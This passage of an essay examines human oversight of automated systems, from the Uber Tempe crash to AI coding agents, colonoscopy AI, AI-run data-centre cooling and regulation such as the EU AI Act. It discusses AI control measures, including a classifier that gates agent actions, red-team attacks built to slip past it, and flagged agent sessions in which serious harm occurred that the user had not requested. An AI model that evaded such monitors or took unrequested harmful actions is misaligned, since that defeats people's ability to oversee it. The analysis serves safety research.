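Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Almost three years later she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, explains that a court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

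The NTSB does not decide legal fault, so its finding of probable cause was not a verdict on Vasquez or Uber. The agency criticised both at length, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

### A neglected duty or a predictable failure

The case against Vasquez is straightforward. Uber banned phones, and she had been trained to watch the road. Video shows her taking her phone out of a backpack before the trip and putting it at the bottom of the centre console. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that time.

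It is harder to say whether watching the road would have saved Herzberg. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. That limit looks cautious, because stopping from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, which would have left roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking.

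Marc Green, who writes on human perception and accidents, objects to judging Vasquez by what an ordinary driver could do. His *Death By Uber 3* cites a simulator experiment in which drivers took about 0.9 seconds to react to a vehicle coming from the side, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4. A supervisor that slow would have missed the NTSB's limit but just met the longer one. Braking too late to stop would still have reduced the force of the impact. Green thinks a collision would have been likely even if Vasquez had been looking ahead, but accepts that she would have had a better chance of avoiding it.

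He also describes a simulator study by Fu and colleagues (2020). Participants stayed alert when their automated car sometimes failed to detect pedestrians. But after a series of trials in which it braked for every pedestrian, most hit one when it finally failed. This supports the view that Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly. However, the participants were not streaming television, and Vasquez set up her phone before she could have grown bored on that night's drive. If complacency explains her choice, it must have developed over earlier trips.

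Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish finds this pattern in press coverage of the Three Mile Island accident, where operators had misleading instruments, and of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots failed to recover from a stall.

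The pattern partly fits Tempe. Within days, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator, Vasquez, might face charges. Elish wrote before prosecutors made their decisions, and the outcome was close to what her argument would predict. But Vasquez had more control than the concept implies. She had a clear view of the road and working brakes, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not see what was happening in their reactor. The official investigation also did little to protect the technology, since it described the software's failures in detail.

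Herzberg would probably have survived, or been hit at a lower speed, if Vasquez had been watching the road. If Volvo's simulations are roughly right, she would probably also have survived with Vasquez distracted, had Uber left Volvo's automatic braking on. Vasquez neglected her job, but Uber could have made that neglect much less dangerous. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe alone and could not reasonably expect all of them to watch the road at every moment. It had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones, so it knew that its rule against phone use and the threat of dismissal were not enough.

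## People supervising AI systems at work, 2025 and 2026

Vasquez supervised one car and had a clear view of the road ahead. Many software developers now supervise AI programs that write code, run it and change files. Some run several at once and get more output than they have time to read. The software records when they approve, refuse or interrupt an action, so we know more about how they supervise than Uber's managers knew about their operators. However, most of the figures come from a company that sells such a program.

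### Agents, permission prompts and automatic approval

An *AI agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for software development. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or needs help. A command can be as harmless as listing the files in a folder or as serious as deleting a customer database.

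A *permission prompt* shows the developer the agent's next action and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code originally asked by default before changing any file or running any command, which could mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

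*Automatic approval* lets the agent act without asking. Developers can allow certain kinds of command in advance or switch off the prompts completely. They can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do little damage, but they must configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced another option in March 2026, in which a classifier, rather than a person, checks each action before it runs and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

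### How carefully people read the prompts

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve 97 per cent if only three requests in a hundred were bad, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, and evidently do push back when they have a real decision to make. But the comparison is an imperfect measure of attention, because users may reject a safe plan when they would rather do the job another way.

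Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5 per cent refused when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

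Mackworth's participants did far better, still catching nearly three in four signals after two hours, but they had nothing else to do. The testers were trying to finish some coding, and nobody had told them to watch for dangerous commands, so their situation was closer to that in Parasuraman's flight simulator. Dangerous commands were probably also easier to miss because they were rare.

The testers also had nothing to lose. A developer whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully, which would suggest that caring about the work helps. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people at different points. Unless the vendor chose those points at random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic published the result while announcing a replacement for the prompts, so it had an interest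 in people doing badly. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands five times as often as the testers, they would still approve nearly a third of them.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with about 750 sessions.

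Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic divided sessions into turns, each running from when the agent starts working until it stops. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted 5 per cent of turns, compared with around 9 per cent for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

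This is plausible, but it also means that a higher rate of interruptions is poor evidence of closer attention. Suppose people never interrupt when they are approving each step, and interrupt a quarter of turns when they are not, however experienced they are. If beginners approve everything automatically in 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users do so in 40 per cent, beginners will interrupt 5 per cent of all turns and experienced users 10 per cent. The assumption is extreme, but it would produce almost the whole pattern that Anthropic found, even if experience made no one more watchful.

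The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users already had enough help or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the conversations by hand.

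Whether interrupting an agent is enough depends on how quickly harm happens and whether someone can undo it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer who notices after half an hour that the agent has been rewriting the wrong file has lost some time but can restore the old version. If the agent has emailed a customer, the developer can't take the message back. Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, while interrupting can work for most others. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible.

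The agent can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This works only if the agent detects that it is in difficulty, as with a driverless car that signals for remote help, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, because they had become complacent, or both.

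*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents need more than a person in the loop. It distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. A developer can switch between these depending on the stakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually has three or four agents working at once and checks in when he needs to. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review.

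Kai's arrangement seems sensible, and probably better than approving hundreds of prompts by reflex. Giving up individual approvals loses little if people approve dangerous commands as readily as the testers did. But nobody can tell from Anthropic's figures whether interruptions have made up for the lost approvals, because the figures don't include harmful actions that users failed to stop. A better test would be to plant harmless faults in sessions with automatic approval and count how many the user catches in time.

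### Giving the check to a machine

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own Auto-review mode.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about commands. Without an automatic check, these users often had no check on what Claude did.

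Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through. Adding a human check in the form of permission prompts would therefore have raised the total blocked to 943, or 89.6 per cent, an improvement of about half a percentage point. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers caught only about one in twenty of the commands that auto mode missed, a lower rate than for the commands as a whole.

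Anthropic did not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in this experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent and be useless. Anthropic's customers do find auto mode usable. At the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included a blocked action, though Anthropic did not report how many of those actions were dangerous.

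Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged as worrying, and had an AI model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, and may have used manual approval for their riskier work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to get past it, and the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. A weakness in a classifier is also likely to affect all its users, whereas careless developers make their mistakes separately.

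If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People are left with the cases that neither the agent nor the classifier could resolve, which is very close to the job Bainbridge described. They will also have had less practice judging commands. But a prompt that appears once a week, after repeated blocks, is much more likely to deserve attention than the two-hundredth prompt of the day. The high rejection rate for plans gives some hope that people will read such a prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

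### More code than reviewers can read

Even if every command is safe, someone has to decide whether the finished code is any good. Developers normally submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the shared code, and a colleague reviews it before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this arrangement at a software company with several hundred engineers.

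In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit each person's spending on AI tools. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

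The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews spread from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests. Reviewers may not have been doing less, though, judging by a rough conversion of these percentages into amounts of work.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
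|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50 | about 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about the same number. He and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The rest of the increase in pull requests came from those approved without comment, which doubled for each reviewer, and those that no person looked at, which increased about ninefold.

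This pattern is what we would expect if reviewers were overloaded. If they had stopped caring, we would expect them to comment on fewer pull requests than before, but they did not. When people did review AI-written code, they wrote about 9 per cent more comments on it than on other code of similar size, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to acceptance. An approval without comment is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have approved the code with little or no reading.

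The obvious signs of bad code did not increase. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change because it caused trouble fell slightly, and developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix shortly after an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Counts of reversals miss many defects, and they won't reveal that nobody understands a piece of code until someone has to change it. Counts of reportable events at German nuclear plants had a similar weakness.

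The company measured completed pull requests per engineer, so a manager would have seen the increase in output as a success without learning that people had stopped reviewing almost a third of the code. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review, decide in advance which changes can go in without it, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. The advice is sound, but it is based on one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and others may have managed the increase better or worse.

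### How developers feel about checking

There is much less evidence about whether developers still find the work meaningful. Anthropic reports that engineers at Kai's company hated "babysitting approval prompts", and that Kai didn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of the prompts that they were moving towards switching off the checks. Developers cited by He and colleagues described reviewing AI output as "an endless stream of AI slop".

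These people disliked a particular part of the job, or had too much of it. None of them said that the software they were building had become pointless. Kai seems to have been glad to stop clicking and get on with his work. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, and was unlikely to choose one who had lost interest in software since agents arrived.

Hackman and Oldham's job characteristics model suggests that people will put less effort into approving commands than into judging plans. Approving commands involves little variety or discretion, and almost no feedback, because a user who approves a bad command may never find out. Judging a plan offers more of all three. The rejection rates fit this prediction, but the number of approval prompts could explain the difference just as well.

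Some people may enjoy their jobs more. When managers at the company in He and colleagues' study started using AI, they submitted about 86 per cent more pull requests, a larger increase than in any other group. AI probably let people who had written little code start contributing again, so they were probably making more and supervising less. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent across the company, which could reflect enthusiasm, pressure or both.

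None of these sources measured how worthwhile the same developers found their work before and after it turned into checking. Without that comparison, the fall in the share of code that people review is evidence that they ran short of time, but no evidence either way about whether they lost their sense of purpose.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A developer who seldom writes code may gradually become worse at judging it. Researchers have looked for this kind of skill loss more directly in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

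Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

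The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged nearly 28 years in practice.

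But the study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers couldn't adjust for. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The clinic with the largest drop started with by far the highest detection rate, so some of its decline may have been a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

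The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become worse, and that trials comparing AI with unassisted doctors may therefore exaggerate its benefits. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection with and without AI.

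The timing is also hard to reconcile with skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, so other changes over time probably don't explain the decline. The same argument makes it less likely that the doctors lost their skill in that period. If AI did cause the decline, a change in habits or attention seems more plausible. Doctors used to a machine that marks growths may have searched less actively on the days when it was off. The researchers assume that over-reliance makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible, but they did not measure any of these.

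Later results have been more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one hospital for three years and found no decline in their ability to find adenomas without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding them improved. The research team included developers of the AI system, so it had an interest in a good result.

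*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway designed to answer the question. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a related but different measure.

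| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers took it away, neither they nor the experienced doctors were reliably better or worse than at the start. The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study, and their results are consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 23 per cent to slightly above where it started. A decline as steep as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a milder one is possible. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which makes rivalry between research groups a less likely explanation for the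 difference.

The Polish study drew several letters from other doctors. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which takes its title from the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may be reallocating their skill. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

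Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. But the Polish doctors already had plenty of practice without AI, because almost half of the examinations counted after its arrival were done without it. If AI did make those doctors worse, practice alone was not enough to prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues also propose measuring doctors' results with and without AI separately, which may be more useful. A hospital that looked only at its combined detection rate could miss a decline in what its doctors can do unaided.

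## Rules for human oversight of AI-run infrastructure

Hospitals can largely decide for themselves how to preserve doctors' ability to work without AI. Companies that let AI run power, water or computing infrastructure will have less freedom, because governments have started to write rules for the people who oversee the AI. These rules mostly concern what operators know and can do, and much less whether they still want to do the job.

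### Google's cooling system

Google was one of the first companies to let an AI control large industrial equipment directly. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, an AI company it owns, built a system that recommended changes to the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff decided whether to make each change. This cut the energy used for cooling by about 40 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and in August 2018 Google announced that the AI was now changing the settings itself at several sites.

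*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that controls cooling in data centres. Every five minutes, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits. That allows up to 288 rounds of changes a day, far too many for anyone to check each one carefully.

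At Google's data centre, operators write the safety limits, and the AI discards any action it is not confident about. A separate control system checks each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings as a result.

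Google staff can end AI control of the cooling at any time, and ordinary automatic rules then take over. This fallback demands less manual skill than the one at Yokkaichi, because a Google operator mainly has to recognise that something is wrong. The rules could still fail if nobody updates them as the building and its equipment change.

Savings under direct AI control grew from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. Gamble and Gao, who wrote on behalf of the developers, do not report how often operators ended AI control or whether they were right to. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still described the system in the present tense in January 2026, but it quoted the 40 per cent saving from when the system made recommendations, so the article is weak evidence of how much the AI controls today.

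### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties, apart from bans, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component protects people or equipment, for example by monitoring water pressure. An AI that only saves energy might therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even if it runs equipment essential to the facility.

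Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to do the following, as far as the circumstances require:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
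- bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 deals with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and usually employs the operator. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Assigning an untrained guard who is not allowed to press the stop button would not comply. Neither article places a duty on the operator personally. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, so courts have yet to decide how much oversight is enough.

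*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) criticises Article 14 of the EU AI Act for mixing precise demands with vague ones. An inspector can easily check that a system has a stop button, but not that its operator properly understands its limits. The article's list of oversight requirements also covers the system's output but not its input, although an operator who doesn't know which sensors feed the AI will struggle to notice when one fails.

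Laws rarely name a psychological error, but the Act names automation bias. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the duty to enable awareness of the bias to be hard to enforce. A provider might satisfy the Act with a warning in the manual, which Bahner and colleagues found less effective than letting people see the machine fail.

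### The CISA guidance

Plant owners can find more practical advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators.

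CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a danger because the AI didn't detect it. The agency advises employers to maintain those skills and to train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. It also says operators should know what to do when the AI's output is wrong, and should ask for an explanation of how the AI reached a decision.

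The guidance does not specify how much practice people need. CISA also lists keeping people trained as a benefit of involving them in the AI's decisions. That seems optimistic, for the reasons Bainbridge gives, if they only approve the AI's recommendations.

CISA is firmer about fallback, saying that employers should be able to return any process to ordinary automation or manual control and should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. It also says they should limit how far AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. In CISA's view, AI such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Google's cooling system fits the advice on fallback well but the advice on human involvement less well, since nobody approves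 its actions.

Employers should also compare the number of false alarms an AI gives with the number of real faults. Suppose a system checks a generator 1,000 times and a fault is present during one of those checks. If the system detects 90 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other checks, about eleven in twelve alarms will be false. Operators who learn this from experience will understandably stop hurrying to respond, however much they care about the generator.

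### Nuclear crews, fixed and flexible

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum crew for existing nuclear power reactors, based on how many reactors and control rooms a site has. A site with one working reactor needs at least two senior operators and two reactor operators on each shift, and a licensed operator must be at the controls at all times. The employer must supply the crew, and each operator must pass the NRC's licensing process.

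Inspectors can check a rule like this by counting, but Peach Bottom met its legal minimum while its operators slept.

A fixed crew also makes less sense for a reactor that can shut down and cool itself without help. In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, a separate framework for advanced reactors, which Congress had told it to complete by the end of 2027. Under the proposal, a company would justify the size of its crew by analysing what people at the plant have to do. If safety did not depend on the operators' actions, they could work under a general licence instead of individual NRC licences.

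The proposal follows Bainbridge's reasoning that a plant can rely less on its operators if it is designed to need their intervention less often. But this depends heavily on the company's analysis. If the company wrongly concludes that nobody will need to act, the plant may have too few people when somebody does.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who work in computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, propose a general test for such rules. They assume that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if they meet four conditions:

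- *Causal power* means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access* means that they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- *Self-control* means that they can choose any available action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions* means that they want to reduce the risk, while taking proper account of other people's interests.

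The conditions roughly match the authority, skill, attention and willingness that an operator can lack. But self-control covers more than discipline. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. They would count this wandering as a lack of self-control, even though the supervisor has done nothing wrong.

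They regard the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility, which gives them a short formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

If they are right, an employer who gives someone an impossible monitoring task cannot fairly blame them for what they miss. The formula also separates responsibility from effectiveness. An alert, well-trained operator who sees a fault but doesn't care enough to act is responsible for the result, but useless as a safeguard.

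An operator's causal power has to be real, because a disconnected stop button gives only the appearance of control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants had a meaningful choice and others did not. After a drone crash, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured what people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Still, operators who think their decisions change nothing have little reason to make them carefully.

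| Condition | EU AI Act | CISA guidance | US nuclear staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Override, safe halt, authority to act | Fallback to ordinary automation or manual control | A licensed person at the controls |
| Epistemic access | Training and output that people can interpret | Training, other sensors, explanations | Licensing |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | Fewer false alarms | A minimum crew |
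| Fitting intentions | Nothing direct | Nothing direct | Nothing direct |

All three sets of rules cover the first two conditions reasonably well and partly address the third, but none directly addresses motivation. Sterz and colleagues explain that the AI Act regulates people's actions and largely leaves out their intentions, though its heavy penalties encourage compliance. Those penalties target companies, so they affect the operator on the night shift only through how the employer responds.

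A law could regulate the working conditions that make people more likely to find their work worthwhile, though it cannot order them to find it so. Sterz and colleagues list motivation and good job design among the things that help people stay attentive, seek information and keep appropriate intentions, and they cite Hackman and Oldham's model. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, similarly suggests that satisfying jobs could make the right intentions more likely. Neither work tested this by giving some overseers better jobs and comparing their results with those of others.

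Before the Barsebäck plant closed, the Swedish nuclear inspectorate required its owner to report monthly on staff motivation. Regulators could require the same of AI-run plants. But an owner who wants to keep a plant running has a reason to report that morale is good, so regulators would also need independent evidence, such as confidential interviews or the results of planted tests.

### Asking for what people cannot do

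Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most oversight rules are based on a mistake. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven, including the first draft of the AI Act, call for meaningful human involvement.

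He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can get round the first kind by having an employee approve every decision without reading it. The second kind depends on people knowing when to overrule an algorithm, but they often reject good advice and follow bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

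American judges made the opposite error, often overruling algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised the number of people in jail. This increase alone does not prove that the judges were wrong, since they may have had information the algorithm lacked. But they also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is much harder to defend.

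Policies of the third kind often require people to understand the algorithm. But in several experiments, explanations led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Green also cites research in which people became worse at detecting a model's errors when they could see how it worked. If these results apply to control rooms, some of the help that the AI Act and CISA recommend could do harm.

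Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that such a program has no purpose if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and needs to be accurate if it does. The judge's involvement did not show that COMPAS was useful or accurate. Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who bought a system to the people who use it, as Elish argues in her work on moral crumple zones.

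Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm works well enough for the stakes, and that it leaves room for as much human judgement as the decision needs. If they planned to rely on human oversight, they would have to test that oversight, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this kind of approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

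Most of Green's evidence concerns decisions about individual people, such as whether to jail a defendant, so it applies imperfectly to machinery. A judge who detains someone never learns whether they would have reoffended, but an operator who ends AI control of a cooling system can soon see what happens to the temperature. Green's demand for evidence does apply well to machinery. The AI Act requires a working stop button but does not clearly require a company to show that a tired operator would press it in time.

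The evidence is also less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who caught many of an algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people did better when they had to form their own opinion before seeing the machine's output. He accepts that research could improve human oversight but doesn't say by how much.

### Building distrust into the job

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of Green's evidence and asks how to design an institution on the expectation that its overseers will fail. They may fail because they lack competence or because they have the wrong incentives. The second reason makes motivation relevant again, because this approach to design does not rely on operators caring.

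He borrows the idea from theories of democracy. Citizens can trust a government more when elections, courts and published records protect them from officials who turn out to be untrustworthy. Similarly, people would have better grounds to trust an AI system if its overseers were also subject to checks.

Laux distinguishes two degrees of oversight. First-degree overseers can influence a decision before it takes effect, as Google's staff did when they approved each recommendation. Second-degree overseers correct decisions afterwards, for example by auditing the system's records. Institutions need to guard against incompetence and bad incentives in both groups, since auditors can lose interest too.

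He proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions, though he thinks they can also be relevant to companies. In an AI-run plant, they might work like this:

- *Justification:* operators record why they overruled the AI, and managers record why they gave it more control.
- *Periodical mandates:* an operator's permission to supervise the AI expires unless they pass a new test.
- *Collective decisions:* no one can loosen a safety limit alone.
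- *Limited competence of institutions:* the department that runs the AI has no power over the department that evaluates it.
- *Justiciability and accountability:* staff or neighbours can challenge a decision before an independent body.
- *Transparency:* inspectors can read the AI's records and the operators' interventions.

Several of these principles would have helped in earlier cases. The fourth would have barred Uber's head of operations from also serving as its safety manager. The fifth might have given the engineers at Peach Bottom somewhere to take their concerns before they turned to the NRC.

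Institutional distrust also has drawbacks. Sterz and colleagues warn that an operator who has to write a report after every override may let a bad decision stand. An employer could reduce this risk by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including some in which the operator did not override. Extra checks can also make staff feel distrusted, as Tyler warned, or displace the work, as in the American missile force. Checks on a role are easier to accept when they apply equally to managers.

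Laux therefore partly answers Green. His principles could expose poor oversight and limit the damage from it, but they would not make anybody better at watching a reliable machine. They also require more people, such as auditors, to stay conscientious, and those people can stop caring just as operators can.

### When to leave the operator out

Green would rely mainly on the algorithm for decisions that need little human judgement, provided the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse.

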